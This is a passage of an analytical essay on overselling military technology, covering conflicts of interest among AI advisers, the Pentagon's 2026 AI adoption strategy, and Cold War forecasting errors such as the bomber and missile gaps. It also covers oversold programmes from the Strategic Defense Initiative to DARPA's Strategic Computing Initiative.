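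The NSA officials had used Mythos for real work, so their opinion is worth more than a sales pitch. But they also wanted to keep a tool they valued, and outside experts can't see what they compared it with. Mythos may have found weaknesses that no other method would have found, or it may have found weaknesses somewhat faster than the agency's existing software. The agency has a good reason for secrecy, because publishing the details could show an adversary where to attack.

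Secrecy also limits who can object. The people with access to a classified AI system are mostly those who built it, bought it or use it, and several of these groups look bad if it fails. A critic with a security clearance may know that a public claim is false but be unable to explain why without breaking the law. Sponsors' promises can also be secret. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy has a classified annex of "special initiatives", so outsiders will be unable to tell whether those projects did what was promised.

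### Advisers with money at stake

Officials who can't judge a technology themselves ask outsiders who can, and many of the people who know AI best have invested in it. The best-known American case is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress gave a broad mandate to advise on developing AI for national security. According to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) republished, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee appointed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who went on to chair the commission. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021), which presented the commission's final recommendations to Congress, described its members as a diverse group that included technologists and business executives. EPIC, a privacy group critical of the commission, notes that the commission boasted of affecting legislation almost immediately.

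Schmidt kept investing while he held the post. His private foundation put $17 million into an investment fund in 2019, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. His financial disclosure form ran to 38 pages, far longer than those of the other commissioners, and EPIC reports that the government withheld all of it in response to a freedom-of-information request. People close to Schmidt replied that he had disclosed his investments in a private filing to the government, Newsio reports. That answers the charge that he hid them from ethics officials, but a private filing didn't help members of Congress decide how much weight to give his advice.

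The rules required little more of him. In 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bar people with conflicts of interest from such commissions, but the Senate did not pass it. Each federal agency also chooses its own ethics officers. There are more than 4,000 of them across the government, and no single person is in charge of them.

None of this proves that Schmidt's money changed his advice. The Tech Transparency Project complains that he had business ties to China's AI industry while warning Americans about it. But an investor with such ties would probably lose from tougher American restrictions on Chinese companies, so the ties can't easily explain his warnings. His investments in American AI are a more plausible source of bias. The commission recommended that the government pay for a national AI research infrastructure, and Leach cites criticism that this would steer public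 money towards research that suits large technology companies. But university scientists with no shares in those companies could also want that infrastructure.

After the commission finished, Schmidt and two of its other leaders formed a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with money from a Schmidt fund. One of the two was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. The project's advisers included Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defence, and Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House committee whose chairman had appointed Schmidt to the commission. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that Work and Flournoy were also advising SparkCognition Government Services, an AI contractor. A representative of the project said that legal counsel would closely monitor all potential conflicts. Counsel can stop an adviser from working on a particular contract,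 but ordinary conflict rules don't cover general advice to spend more on AI, which favours almost every AI company.

Former officials who move into venture capital can gain much more than a consulting fee. Suppose a fund owns 10% of a defence start-up worth $200 million, and a former official receives 2% of the fund's profits. If a military contract helps to raise the start-up's value to $1 billion, the fund gains $80 million and the official $1.6 million. A serving official who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid antagonising investors. The opposing argument is that former officials know what soldiers need, and that start-ups without their advice would waste years building the wrong product. The same person can have both useful expertise and a financial interest, so it matters whether listeners know about the interest.

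### A strategy that rewards adoption

Some officials have staked their reputations on AI. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His strategy (Department of War, 2026) set up seven leading projects, each with monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. It treats adoption rates as "decisive variables". Officials must rank a wider set of AI projects by speed and impact, and exercises that don't use AI meaningfully face a funding review. Meeting the 30-day deadline for new models becomes a primary criterion in choosing suppliers.

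This push predates Hegseth. Defense One (2026) found that the new strategy had much in common with its 2023 predecessor, which also stressed rapid adoption of commercial models, though the new one was far more specific. The military services have followed. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink expects every leader to "champion this effort" and calls its success "not optional". An officer given that instruction will find it awkward to report that an AI tool doesn't work.

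The strategy also gives officials a reason to act on claims they doubt. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where "imperfect alignment" means AI that doesn't behave quite as its users intend. Suppose that rejecting a system that works does harm *M*, and adopting one that fails does harm *D*. An official who wants to minimize expected harm should adopt the system whenever the probability that it works is above *D* / (*D* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If rejecting a working system is four times as harmful, the threshold falls to 20%, and the official should adopt even a system with a 75% chance of failing.

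This may be a sensible way to run a race as long as *M* and *D* measure harm to the country, but it becomes a problem when they measure harm to the official's career. It also does harm when the official defends the decision by telling a budget committee that the system works, because the committee will think the official was confident in the system when the decision was a gamble.

Measuring usage can also hide failures. If 800 people in an office of 1,000 use an AI tool every week, and it saves each of them 30 minutes of drafting but adds 40 minutes of checking, the 80% adoption rate looks good while the office loses 133 hours a week. The strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact", which would reveal the loss if someone collected them properly, but usage is much easier to count.

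The strategy is ambiguous about testing. It orders the removal of "blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation. This could mean removing obstacles that delay tests, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing itself is considered an obstacle. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not in statute. A commentary in Inkstick argues that such haste raises serious questions about performance and price. But the strategy also calls for putting AI in operators' hands and getting feedback "within days not years", and a bad tool may fail sooner when hundreds of soldiers use it than in a contractor's laboratory. That benefit depends on whether the soldiers' complaints reach anyone who can cancel the project.

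### Why governments need enthusiasts

If officials wait for complete evidence, the technology may be out of date by the time they have it. Respondents to a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues agreed almost completely, in their open answers, that AI is advancing faster than the national security community realises and that the community adapts too slowly. When asked what holds back military use of AI, roughly a quarter of respondents blamed slow and outdated procurement. One said that tolerance for a failed programme was "almost zero", and another said that the military would not integrate AI successfully unless it was willing to experiment and see some tools fail.

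In an organisation like that, somebody has to argue for a new system before there is proof that it works, or nobody will pay for the trial that could provide it. The arithmetic of *M* and *D* supports this. A three-month trial with 50 users costs little if it fails, so a small chance of success is enough to justify it. Failure is far more damaging if the same system is deployed across a whole command or used to choose targets, so those uses need much stronger evidence. An enthusiast can help get the trial started, but someone with less invested in the result should judge it.

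Government also has people who can judge these claims. The NSA's specialists, for example, can try a model on their own networks before judging it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, wrote a foreword to the practitioner survey. They expect AI to be extraordinarily powerful, but they also write that military algorithms failed in the Pentagon's early projects where the data was dirtiest, where testing fell short and where the stakes were highest. Such people are unevenly spread, however, and the official deciding whether to buy a logistics model may never meet one.

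## What do the bomber gap and the missile gap show?

Twice in the 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in the means of delivering nuclear weapons. Both scares rested on secret estimates that most legislators and outside experts couldn't check. The US government has since declassified many of these estimates, so historians can compare each agency's forecasts with what the Soviet Union built. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) brings together two detailed accounts, one by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter of the CIA and the other by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Much of the other history also comes from the CIA or its former staff and portrays the agency rather favorably, but the agencies wrote down their forecasts before anyone knew whether they were right.

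### The bomber gap

In July 1955 American air attachés at an air show in Moscow counted 28 Bisons, which were new long-range jet bombers. US Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it displayed. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets had apparently flown the same ten aircraft past the stand more than once, in different formations. Kaplan notes that nobody ever confirmed this.

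The air show seemed to support a forecast that analysts were already building from other evidence. They had worked out the floor space of the Bison factory from wartime German photographs, then assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice, and that a second factory would follow. Errors in such a series of estimates multiply. If three of the figures are each 50% too high, the forecast is 1.5³, or about 3.4, times the correct number. Analysts also relied on American studies suggesting that the Soviet Union would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to hit its likely targets, which made a forecast of about 500 look right.

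A group of CIA economists challenged the Air Force's assumption that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten, after studying the tail numbers on aircraft that the attachés had photographed. If the assumption was right, some numbers should have ended in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The economists found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none of the others. They concluded that each batch contained five aircraft and that the factory was making about half as many as the official estimate said. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh everything else it knew. Army intelligence, whose service competed with the Air Force for money, sided with the CIA.

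Between 20 June and 10 July 1956 the U-2, a new high-altitude spy plane, made eight flights behind the Iron Curtain. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the U-2's photographs disproved the Air Force's claim that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bisons. The forecasts came down more slowly. In May 1957 the CIA memo *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* compared the previous year's projections with the number of aircraft the agency then believed were in service. The table adds the fleet's eventual size, from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

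| Soviet aircraft | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Bison jet bombers, mid-1957 | About 90 | 35–45 (CIA figure, May 1957) |
| Bear turboprop bombers, mid-1957 | About 130 | 30–40 (CIA figure, May 1957) |
| All heavy bombers, mid-1960 | About 800 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |

The national estimate for 1957 still projected 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for 1960. John Eisenhower, the president's son and aide, noted in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* that the next year's estimate cut this to between 100 and 200. The photographs could show that the Soviet Union had few bombers, but not how many it planned to build. Meanwhile, the United States had sped up production of its B-52 bomber, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

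### The missile gap

By then the worry had moved to missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. Until that year, US intelligence agencies had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After Sputnik they brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959, and in December 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961. Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence kept its discredited figure of 500 bombers and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". Garthoff, who had worked on such estimates, puts more weight on limited information and a "somewhat panicked reaction" to the Soviet launches.

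A month after Sputnik, a panel of outside experts gave President Dwight Eisenhower the Gaither report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957). It began as part of a study of civil defence and bomb shelters, and more than ninety people took part, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The report warned that by 1959 America's bomber force might be "almost completely vulnerable" to Soviet ICBMs. According to a press account in the CIA's files, it recommended spending another $19 billion on weapons and $25 billion on civil defence over five years. A memo published by the State Department shows that an intelligence official reviewed the report and found that almost all its significant claims about Soviet capabilities were also in the official's own Senate testimony that month. The panel had therefore probably relied on the same estimates as everyone else, so its many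 contributors did not provide independent confirmation of the threat.

From 1960 the agencies disagreed openly in their secret estimates. The figures below count launchers, since a missile without one can't be fired.

| Estimate issued | Date forecast | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the majority's range | 4 |
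| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | 250 | Same as the majority | 91 |

By 1958, politicians had taken up the issue. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential hopes and a former secretary of the Air Force, was getting information from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who now worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas ICBM. Lanphier told Allen Dulles, the CIA director, that Dulles's staff were misleading him about the number of Soviet missile tests. An interagency committee investigated and found only six ICBM tests. It suspected that Lanphier's sources had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

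Lanphier had one good argument. Convair needed at least 20 tests before it could declare a missile ready, so a country that had run only six could not have 100 in service within a year or two. Lanphier concluded that the CIA had missed some tests. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly accepted that they had counted correctly and that the forecast was wrong.

The administration's critics saw the lower forecast as a political trick. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, told Congress that intelligence agencies now considered what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson summoned Dulles to explain why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles replied that the agencies had better evidence, but Congress did not know about the U-2, which had supplied some of it. In Parkinson and Potter's account of the hearing, Dulles also told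 the senators that the Air Force expected faster growth, so Kaplan slightly overstates when he writes that they knew nothing of the wide disagreements among the agencies.

John Kennedy made the missile gap a major issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. At the time, the press credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of operational launchers, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a recollection from the NSA. President Eisenhower was less worried. He had asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the aide reported that the earlier estimates had depended on a second Bison factory that the Soviets never built.

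The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, which ended the flights over its territory. In August, the first fully successful satellite in the Corona programme returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The following spring, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax. But on 6 September 1961, the agencies' estimates of the existing Soviet force still ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, according to a memo published by the State Department.

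Two weeks later, a new estimate ended the controversy. In the State Department's edition of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Only the Air Force dissented, with a figure of about 50. The United States already had about 40 ICBMs, according to a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* likens the episode to recent warnings of an AI gap with China. It repeats Ellsberg's statement that the 1961 estimate counted "exactly four" Soviet missiles, but the declassified text gives no such count. Analysts established the figure of four later, so even the corrected estimate was too high.

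The Kennedy administration kept building missiles after it learned that the missile gap did not exist. William Hartung writes in Defense One that it planned 1,200 ICBMs although its own analysts said far fewer would deter an attack. It did turn down a proposal for as many as 10,000 from the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles.

### Why the forecasts were too high

In August 1960, according to the State Department's text of *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies admitted that they had "no direct evidence" of how fast the Soviet Union was making ICBMs and had not identified a single operational launch site beyond the known test range. By then analysts had examined about 95 suspected sites. CIA officers calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they couldn't explain why nobody had seen any sign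 of them. The Air Force concluded that the United States was failing to detect the evidence. Some officers in the Strategic Air Command claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a theory that no unsuccessful search could disprove. Army intelligence correctly argued in a footnote that finding so little was itself important evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

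With little evidence to go on, the agencies estimated what the Soviet Union could build, and their readers often took these estimates as predictions of what it would build. The bomber estimate of March 1956, reprinted in the CIA's history, did distinguish between the two. It described forces that the Soviet Union "could acquire, and which we believe it is likely to acquire", but warned that nobody could say with confidence that it would have them by 1959. The phrase "bomber gap" left out that warning. Estimators also leaned towards the worst plausible case, because they thought that an underestimate might lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only waste some money. Today's Pentagon strategy justifies rapid adoption of AI in a similar way. This reasoning is defensible as long as everyone who uses the estimate knows that it is a worst case.

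Many users of the missile forecasts did not know how much the forecasts differed between agencies. After 1958 the government stopped sending national estimates to contractors, including RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. RAND's analysts then got their figures from the Air Force, whose forecasts were the highest in Washington. They thought they were being careful when they tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They had no way of knowing that some agencies expected only 50.

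Each service's forecast also matched its budget interest. The Air Force, which wanted a large missile force of its own, expected the most Soviet ICBMs. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected the fewest, and the CIA was in between. Budget interest can explain these differences, but not why every agency's forecast was too high. The Army and Navy had reason to prefer a low number, yet their August 1960 forecast for mid-1963 was still more than twice the true figure. Most analysts in every agency had assumed that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM widely, but Soviet leaders had decided that it was too cumbersome and were waiting for a better model.

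Suspicion about motives even did some harm, because it helped lead officials to dismiss the most accurate forecasts they had, which came from the Army and Navy. Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took those forecasts seriously, partly because they so plainly helped the two services' budgets. The Navy also lacked credibility because the head of its intelligence office had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

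Some experts with a stake in missiles gave evidence against a Soviet crash programme. In 1959 a panel that advised Dulles included people from missile companies and a general from the Air Force's own missile division. It had expected 30 to 40 Soviet ICBM tests by that summer, and when it learned there had been 25, it concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. The panel still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962, but its finding helped to end the belief in a crash programme.

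### Team B

In the mid-1970s several members of a board that advised the president on intelligence complained that the CIA had become complacent about Soviet power. They asked for a second opinion from outsiders with access to the same secrets. William Colby, then CIA director, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The outsiders were already known to take a darker view of Soviet aims than the CIA did. Their panel, called Team B, wrote a critique of that year's estimate, and somebody soon leaked its main conclusions to the press.

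Team B's central argument was about Soviet intentions. In the text reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), Team B objected that the CIA treated deterring a war and preparing to fight one as alternatives. It argued that Soviet planners saw the two as complementary and might seriously believe that they could fight and win a nuclear war if deterrence failed.

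Garthoff finds that almost all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the real number was 235. It predicted a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It saw no sign that the civilian economy would limit the Soviet military, but Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of military spending and did not raise it again for nine years. The panel also treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of tracking submarines as cause for alarm, much as the Air Force had reasoned about the missing missiles.

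One argument for Team B is that the CIA had badly underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s. Another is that a second team can notice an assumption that all the regular agencies share. Parts of the panel's main argument are also sound. Garthoff himself writes that Soviet strategy called for an all-out offensive in Europe if war came, and the official 1976 estimate agreed that the Soviets wanted to be able to fight and survive a nuclear war. But a country can prepare to fight a war without expecting to win it, and Garthoff knows of no evidence that Soviet leaders ever thought they could win.

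Garthoff took part in these debates and is not neutral, but the count of bombers doesn't depend on anyone's politics. The exercise's main weakness was its choice of members. A panel picked for its hawkish views can show how hawks read the evidence, and it may find real faults, but its members' agreement is not evidence that they are right. A second panel with the opposite leaning, given the same files, would have shown how much the conclusions depended on who was asked.

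### When the estimates were too low

While American agencies were exaggerating the Soviet threat to the United States, they underestimated the Soviet forces aimed at Europe and Asia. In the 1960s they also underestimated Soviet ICBMs.

| Soviet force | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Medium bombers | To level off at about 700 by 1958 | More than 1,400 in 1960 |
| Launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles | To level off at 250 in 1961 | 709 in 1964 |
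| ICBM launchers, mid-1969 | 400–700 (forecast in 1963) | 858 |
| ICBM launchers, mid-1970 | 400–700 (forecast in 1964) | 1,371 |

Garthoff attributes the first two errors to American analysts' habit of assuming that Soviet priorities mirrored their own. The analysts thought mainly about attacks across the Arctic, while Soviet planners worried about nearby NATO forces. On ICBMs, the estimators assumed that the Soviet Union would be satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack, even if the United States had more. The Air Force's own forecast for 1970 was 600 to 900 ICBMs, which was also far too low, even though the Air Force had the most to gain from a high number.

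In two better-known cases, analysts underestimated other countries' progress on nuclear weapons themselves. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and the Soviets tested one the following month. After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors found that Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme was much larger than Western governments had realised. Secrecy left analysts short of evidence in these cases too, and the direction of an error depends on the assumptions that people use in place of evidence. The Navy's intelligence chief had worked at an American nuclear laboratory during the Second World War and, Kaplan writes, could not believe that another country had the brains to repeat what its scientists had done.

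### What corrected the errors

The CIA economists' work on tail numbers was good evidence, but it did not settle their dispute with the Air Force. Far more was settled by U-2 and Corona photographs of airfields and missile sites, and by Penkovsky's documents and reports from inside the Soviet military. None of this information depended on the Air Force's assumptions, on Convair, or on Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about mass-producing missiles, which CIA analysts had accepted as fact in 1959. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* also recommended patiently collecting information from independent and varied sources to guard against deliberate trickery.

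The CIA also had an interest in winning the argument, because its analysts wanted a larger role in judging Soviet strength. That interest mattered less once there were photographs, which other agencies could examine too. The photographs had to cover a large area, because showing that there were few missile sites took a thorough search, while a single picture could prove that one existed. In September 1961 the agencies claimed good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they set the top of their estimate at 25 launchers partly to allow for any sites they had missed.

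Observation improved counts of existing weapons much more than forecasts of future ones. In 1966, after years of satellite photography, the agencies knew fairly accurately how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had. But they predicted 800 to 1,200 for 1976, when the actual number, by then limited by treaty, was 1,601. Their 1970 range of possible future forces, 1,350 to 2,100 launchers, included the right number, but Garthoff considers it too wide to have been of much use.

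## What happened when earlier military technologies were oversold?

A government can test its own weapons, unlike a rival's missiles, and it keeps records of what it paid and what it got. Those records make it possible to compare what a weapon's promoters first claimed with what soldiers eventually received. They also show that exaggeration is only one of several reasons programmes fail.

### A missile shield, an army, a gun and a headset

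American officials have promised a defence against nuclear missiles more than once. In 1966 Stanley Resor, the secretary of the army, said that engineers had solved all the major problems of a system called Nike-X, according to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*. Its successor began operating at a single site in 1975, and the government closed the site within months because of the cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a much larger goal, a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He warned that the work might not be finished by the end of the century, but some supporters of what became the Strategic Defense Initiative were less careful. That December the physicist Edward Teller told the White House science adviser that a laser powered by a nuclear explosion was entering its engineering phase, but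 nobody built a working weapon of that kind.

The Strategic Defense Initiative cost about $30 billion in ten years. In June 1984, after three misses, an Army interceptor hit a dummy warhead in space. Congressional auditors later reported that the Army had heated the target and turned it side-on, which made it easier for the interceptor to find. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists would need at least another decade of research just to judge whether lasers and particle beams could defend against ballistic missiles. David Parnas, a software expert, had already resigned from an advisory panel because he thought nobody could ever trust the software. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Clinton administration renamed the programme and shifted its focus mainly to defence against shorter-range missiles. The research helped to produce later interceptors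 that destroy a warhead by colliding with it, but it did not produce the missile shield that the programme was meant to build.

In 2003 the Army began full development of Future Combat Systems, a family of light armoured vehicles, robots, drones and sensors joined by a wireless network. The Army and its lead contractor, Boeing, argued that soldiers who saw the enemy first would need less armour, so the vehicles could be light enough to fly to a war in ordinary transport aircraft. Most of the critical technologies were immature when development began. The programme's estimated cost rose from about $92 billion to about $160 billion, and the vehicles grew heavier as the Army learned what roadside bombs in Iraq did to light vehicles. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, cancelled the vehicles in 2009, by which time the Army had spent at least $19 billion. Soldiers then tested several of the surviving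 sensors and robots. Most proved unreliable, and the Army dropped most of them too.

A railgun uses electricity instead of explosives to fire a shell at several times the speed of sound. A former vice president of the contractor BAE Systems said it would "revolutionize naval warfare", and Navy officials called it transformational. They had a serious economic argument. *China Bolted an Electromagnetic Railgun to the Bow of a Type 072III* (Kazianis, 2026) gives an estimated price of $25,000 to $85,000 for a high-speed shell, against $1.4 million for a Harpoon missile. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years. In tests the gun reached the promised speeds, but it fired slowly, needed more electricity than most ships could spare, and required a new barrel after about two dozen shots. The Navy cancelled it in 2021 without taking it to sea. China put a railgun on a landing ship in 2017,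 and Chinese railgun developers claim to have fired 120 rounds in a row without a failure. If they did, the American gun's worst problem was solvable.

The Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), was supposed to give soldiers night vision, maps and the positions of friends and enemies in one display. The Army signed a prototype agreement with Microsoft in 2018, worth about $480 million, and a production agreement in 2021, worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Toh and Gledhill (2025), in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, date the larger award to 2018, which seems to conflate the two agreements. They report that the Pentagon's inspector general found in a 2022 audit that programme officials had not defined what level of soldier acceptance would count as success. The inspector general warned that the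 Army could waste the whole $21.9 billion on a device soldiers might not want to use. A member of Congress said that most soldiers in one test reported at least one physical impairment.

By October 2025 the Army had spent $1.5 billion on the headset and ordered prototypes of a successor. Anduril had taken over the contract after Microsoft failed to produce an effective prototype, and it planned to improve the headset using AI.

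### "One target, one bomb"

A weapon can succeed and still be oversold. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors published impressive figures for the precision weapons that had helped drive Iraq out of Kuwait. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an audit by the office that examines federal spending for Congress, compared many of these claims with wartime records.

Texas Instruments, which made the guidance system for the most advanced laser-guided bombs, advertised "one target, one bomb", and defence officials adopted the phrase. In a sample of 20 targets, GAO found none that had received just one of these bombs. The average was four, and the maximum was ten. Each bomb cost more than $30,000, so a planner who believed the slogan would budget about $30,000 per target, while the average in the sample implies more than $120,000. At four bombs per target, a stock of 1,000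 would cover 250 targets instead of 1,000.

The Pentagon also reported that 80% of the bombs dropped by F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets. But crews released a bomb on only about 75% of planned strikes, because of bad weather and other problems, so only about 60% of planned strikes resulted in a reported hit. About a third of the reported hits also lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other records, and excluding them lowers the figure to about 40%. GAO put the true rate between 41% and 60%, which it still considered highly effective. The 98% figure for Tomahawk cruise missiles was even less informative, because it counted successful launches rather than hits.

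Air & Space Forces Magazine, published by an association that supports the Air Force, objected to the criticism of the bombs. It put the average at 2.2 guided weapons per target destroyed, compared with 176 bombs per target in Vietnam and 9,000 in the Second World War. It also pointed out that planners often assigned a second bomb as insurance, so the first may have been enough. This is a good objection, because if each bomb independently has an 80% chance of hitting, a second bomb reduces the risk of missing the target from 20% to 4%, and a careful planner will send two. Crews often dropped several bombs before anyone assessed the damage, so the records can't show how many they needed.

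The objection that extra bombs were dropped as insurance is a better defense of the weapon than of the one-bomb slogan, because a planner has to buy the extra bombs too. GAO agreed that laser-guided bombs needed far fewer attempts than unguided ones, and wrote that the combat performance of some advanced systems "may well have been unprecedented". Its evidence was incomplete, since intelligence analysts had assessed the damage at only 357 of the 862 strategic targets in its data. Still, the difference between one bomb and two or four matters to someone deciding how many to buy, though it is much smaller than the difference between any of those numbers and 176 unguided bombs.

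### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The closest precedent for current claims about military AI is the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran from 1983 to 1993 at a cost of $1 billion. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest history of the programme. DARPA commissioned the book and then withdrew its funding. One official had worried that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. The historians never got full access to DARPA's files, but they reached their own conclusions.

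Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, faster computers and AI software, and then see what uses they made possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, knew that generals and members of Congress would find this hard to follow, so he insisted on products. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the official who helped outline the products chose capabilities that seemed likely to come from Kahn's research and would intrigue the armed services.

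| Product | Goal in the 1983 plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Averaged 14 km/h in a 1987 demonstration on a road; cancelled in 1988 |
| Pilot's associate | Help a pilot with everything from navigation to battle tactics | Some useful components; cancelled before the whole assistant was finished |
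| Naval battle management | Judge enemy forces, suggest plans of attack, simulate them and explain the reasoning | Two planning and analysis systems that the Navy used |

The vehicle alone required enormous advances. Its planners wanted an expert system (a program that applies rules collected from human specialists) that could apply 7,000 rules a second, when existing ones managed 50 to 100. Its vision software would need a computer that could run 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when ordinary computers managed 30 to 40 million. That computer had to fit into 15 cubic feet. An earlier draft of the plan stated that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", but the final version still set a ten-year timetable. Work on the vehicle also began before the research that was supposed to supply its parts.

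In its first demonstration in May 1985, the vehicle covered about a kilometre of paved road at 3.5 km/h, a slow walking pace. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. But shadows, dirt on the road and sunlight glinting off pebbles easily confused the vision system. The contractor, Martin Marietta, had to prepare for a public demonstration every few months, so its engineers chose safe, ready-made software that would pass the next test. The program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, and its developers could not even try it in a car park. University researchers who had expected to test new ideas on the vehicle could rarely get time on it. In November 1987 Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told a DARPA review that the project was "too much demo-driven".

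The promises had begun to damage the engineering, because the vehicle had to impress Congress on a fixed date and was therefore poorly suited to trying anything that might fail. The Army, the intended customer, had shown little interest. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target.

The naval project went much better, largely because the Navy wanted it and used early versions at its Pacific headquarters. One system cut a staff job from about 15 hours to 90 minutes. Another went to sea on an aircraft carrier, although it couldn't keep up with events in real time. Its university developers had no security clearances, so they built it with invented data and never saw the data the Navy put into it. Today's AI labs face a similar problem when they sell models for classified work.

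Experts also guessed poorly which parts of AI would advance. Expert systems and computer vision had looked the most promising in 1983, but Roland and Shiman judge them the greatest disappointments. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded their goals. The historians repeat a claim that a logistics program called DART was so useful in the Gulf War that it justified all the money the initiative spent on AI. They do not show the calculation, so the claim is hard to assess.

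### Did disappointment cause the funding cuts?

Ciocca and colleagues describe the Strategic Computing Initiative as a failure that drove money away from AI. The budget records only partly support that account. The first big cut came in 1986, when a new law required automatic reductions in federal spending. Reagan exempted the Strategic Defense Initiative, so other defence research had to absorb its share of the cuts. Within months, DARPA's main computing office lost 31% of its budget. Strategic Computing was then three years old, and the law would have cut its funding whether or not it was keeping its promises.

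Doubts about AI had more influence from late 1987, when the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took over the office. Schwartz thought AI was possible in principle but that existing methods would never achieve it, and compared the effort to rowing to the moon. After Carnegie Mellon's researchers described three years of progress in speech, language and driving, he told them he saw no new ideas. The office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

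Strategic Computing's total budget peaked at $132 million in 1988. Schwartz moved money towards parallel computers, which split a task among many processors and were improving rapidly. By the early 1990s DARPA had quietly replaced the goal of machine intelligence with high-performance computing, and Roland and Shiman note that Congress never demanded an explanation of what had happened to the original promises. Disappointment did cost AI researchers money, but mainly through one sceptical official's decisions, and after a budget law had already caused much of the loss.

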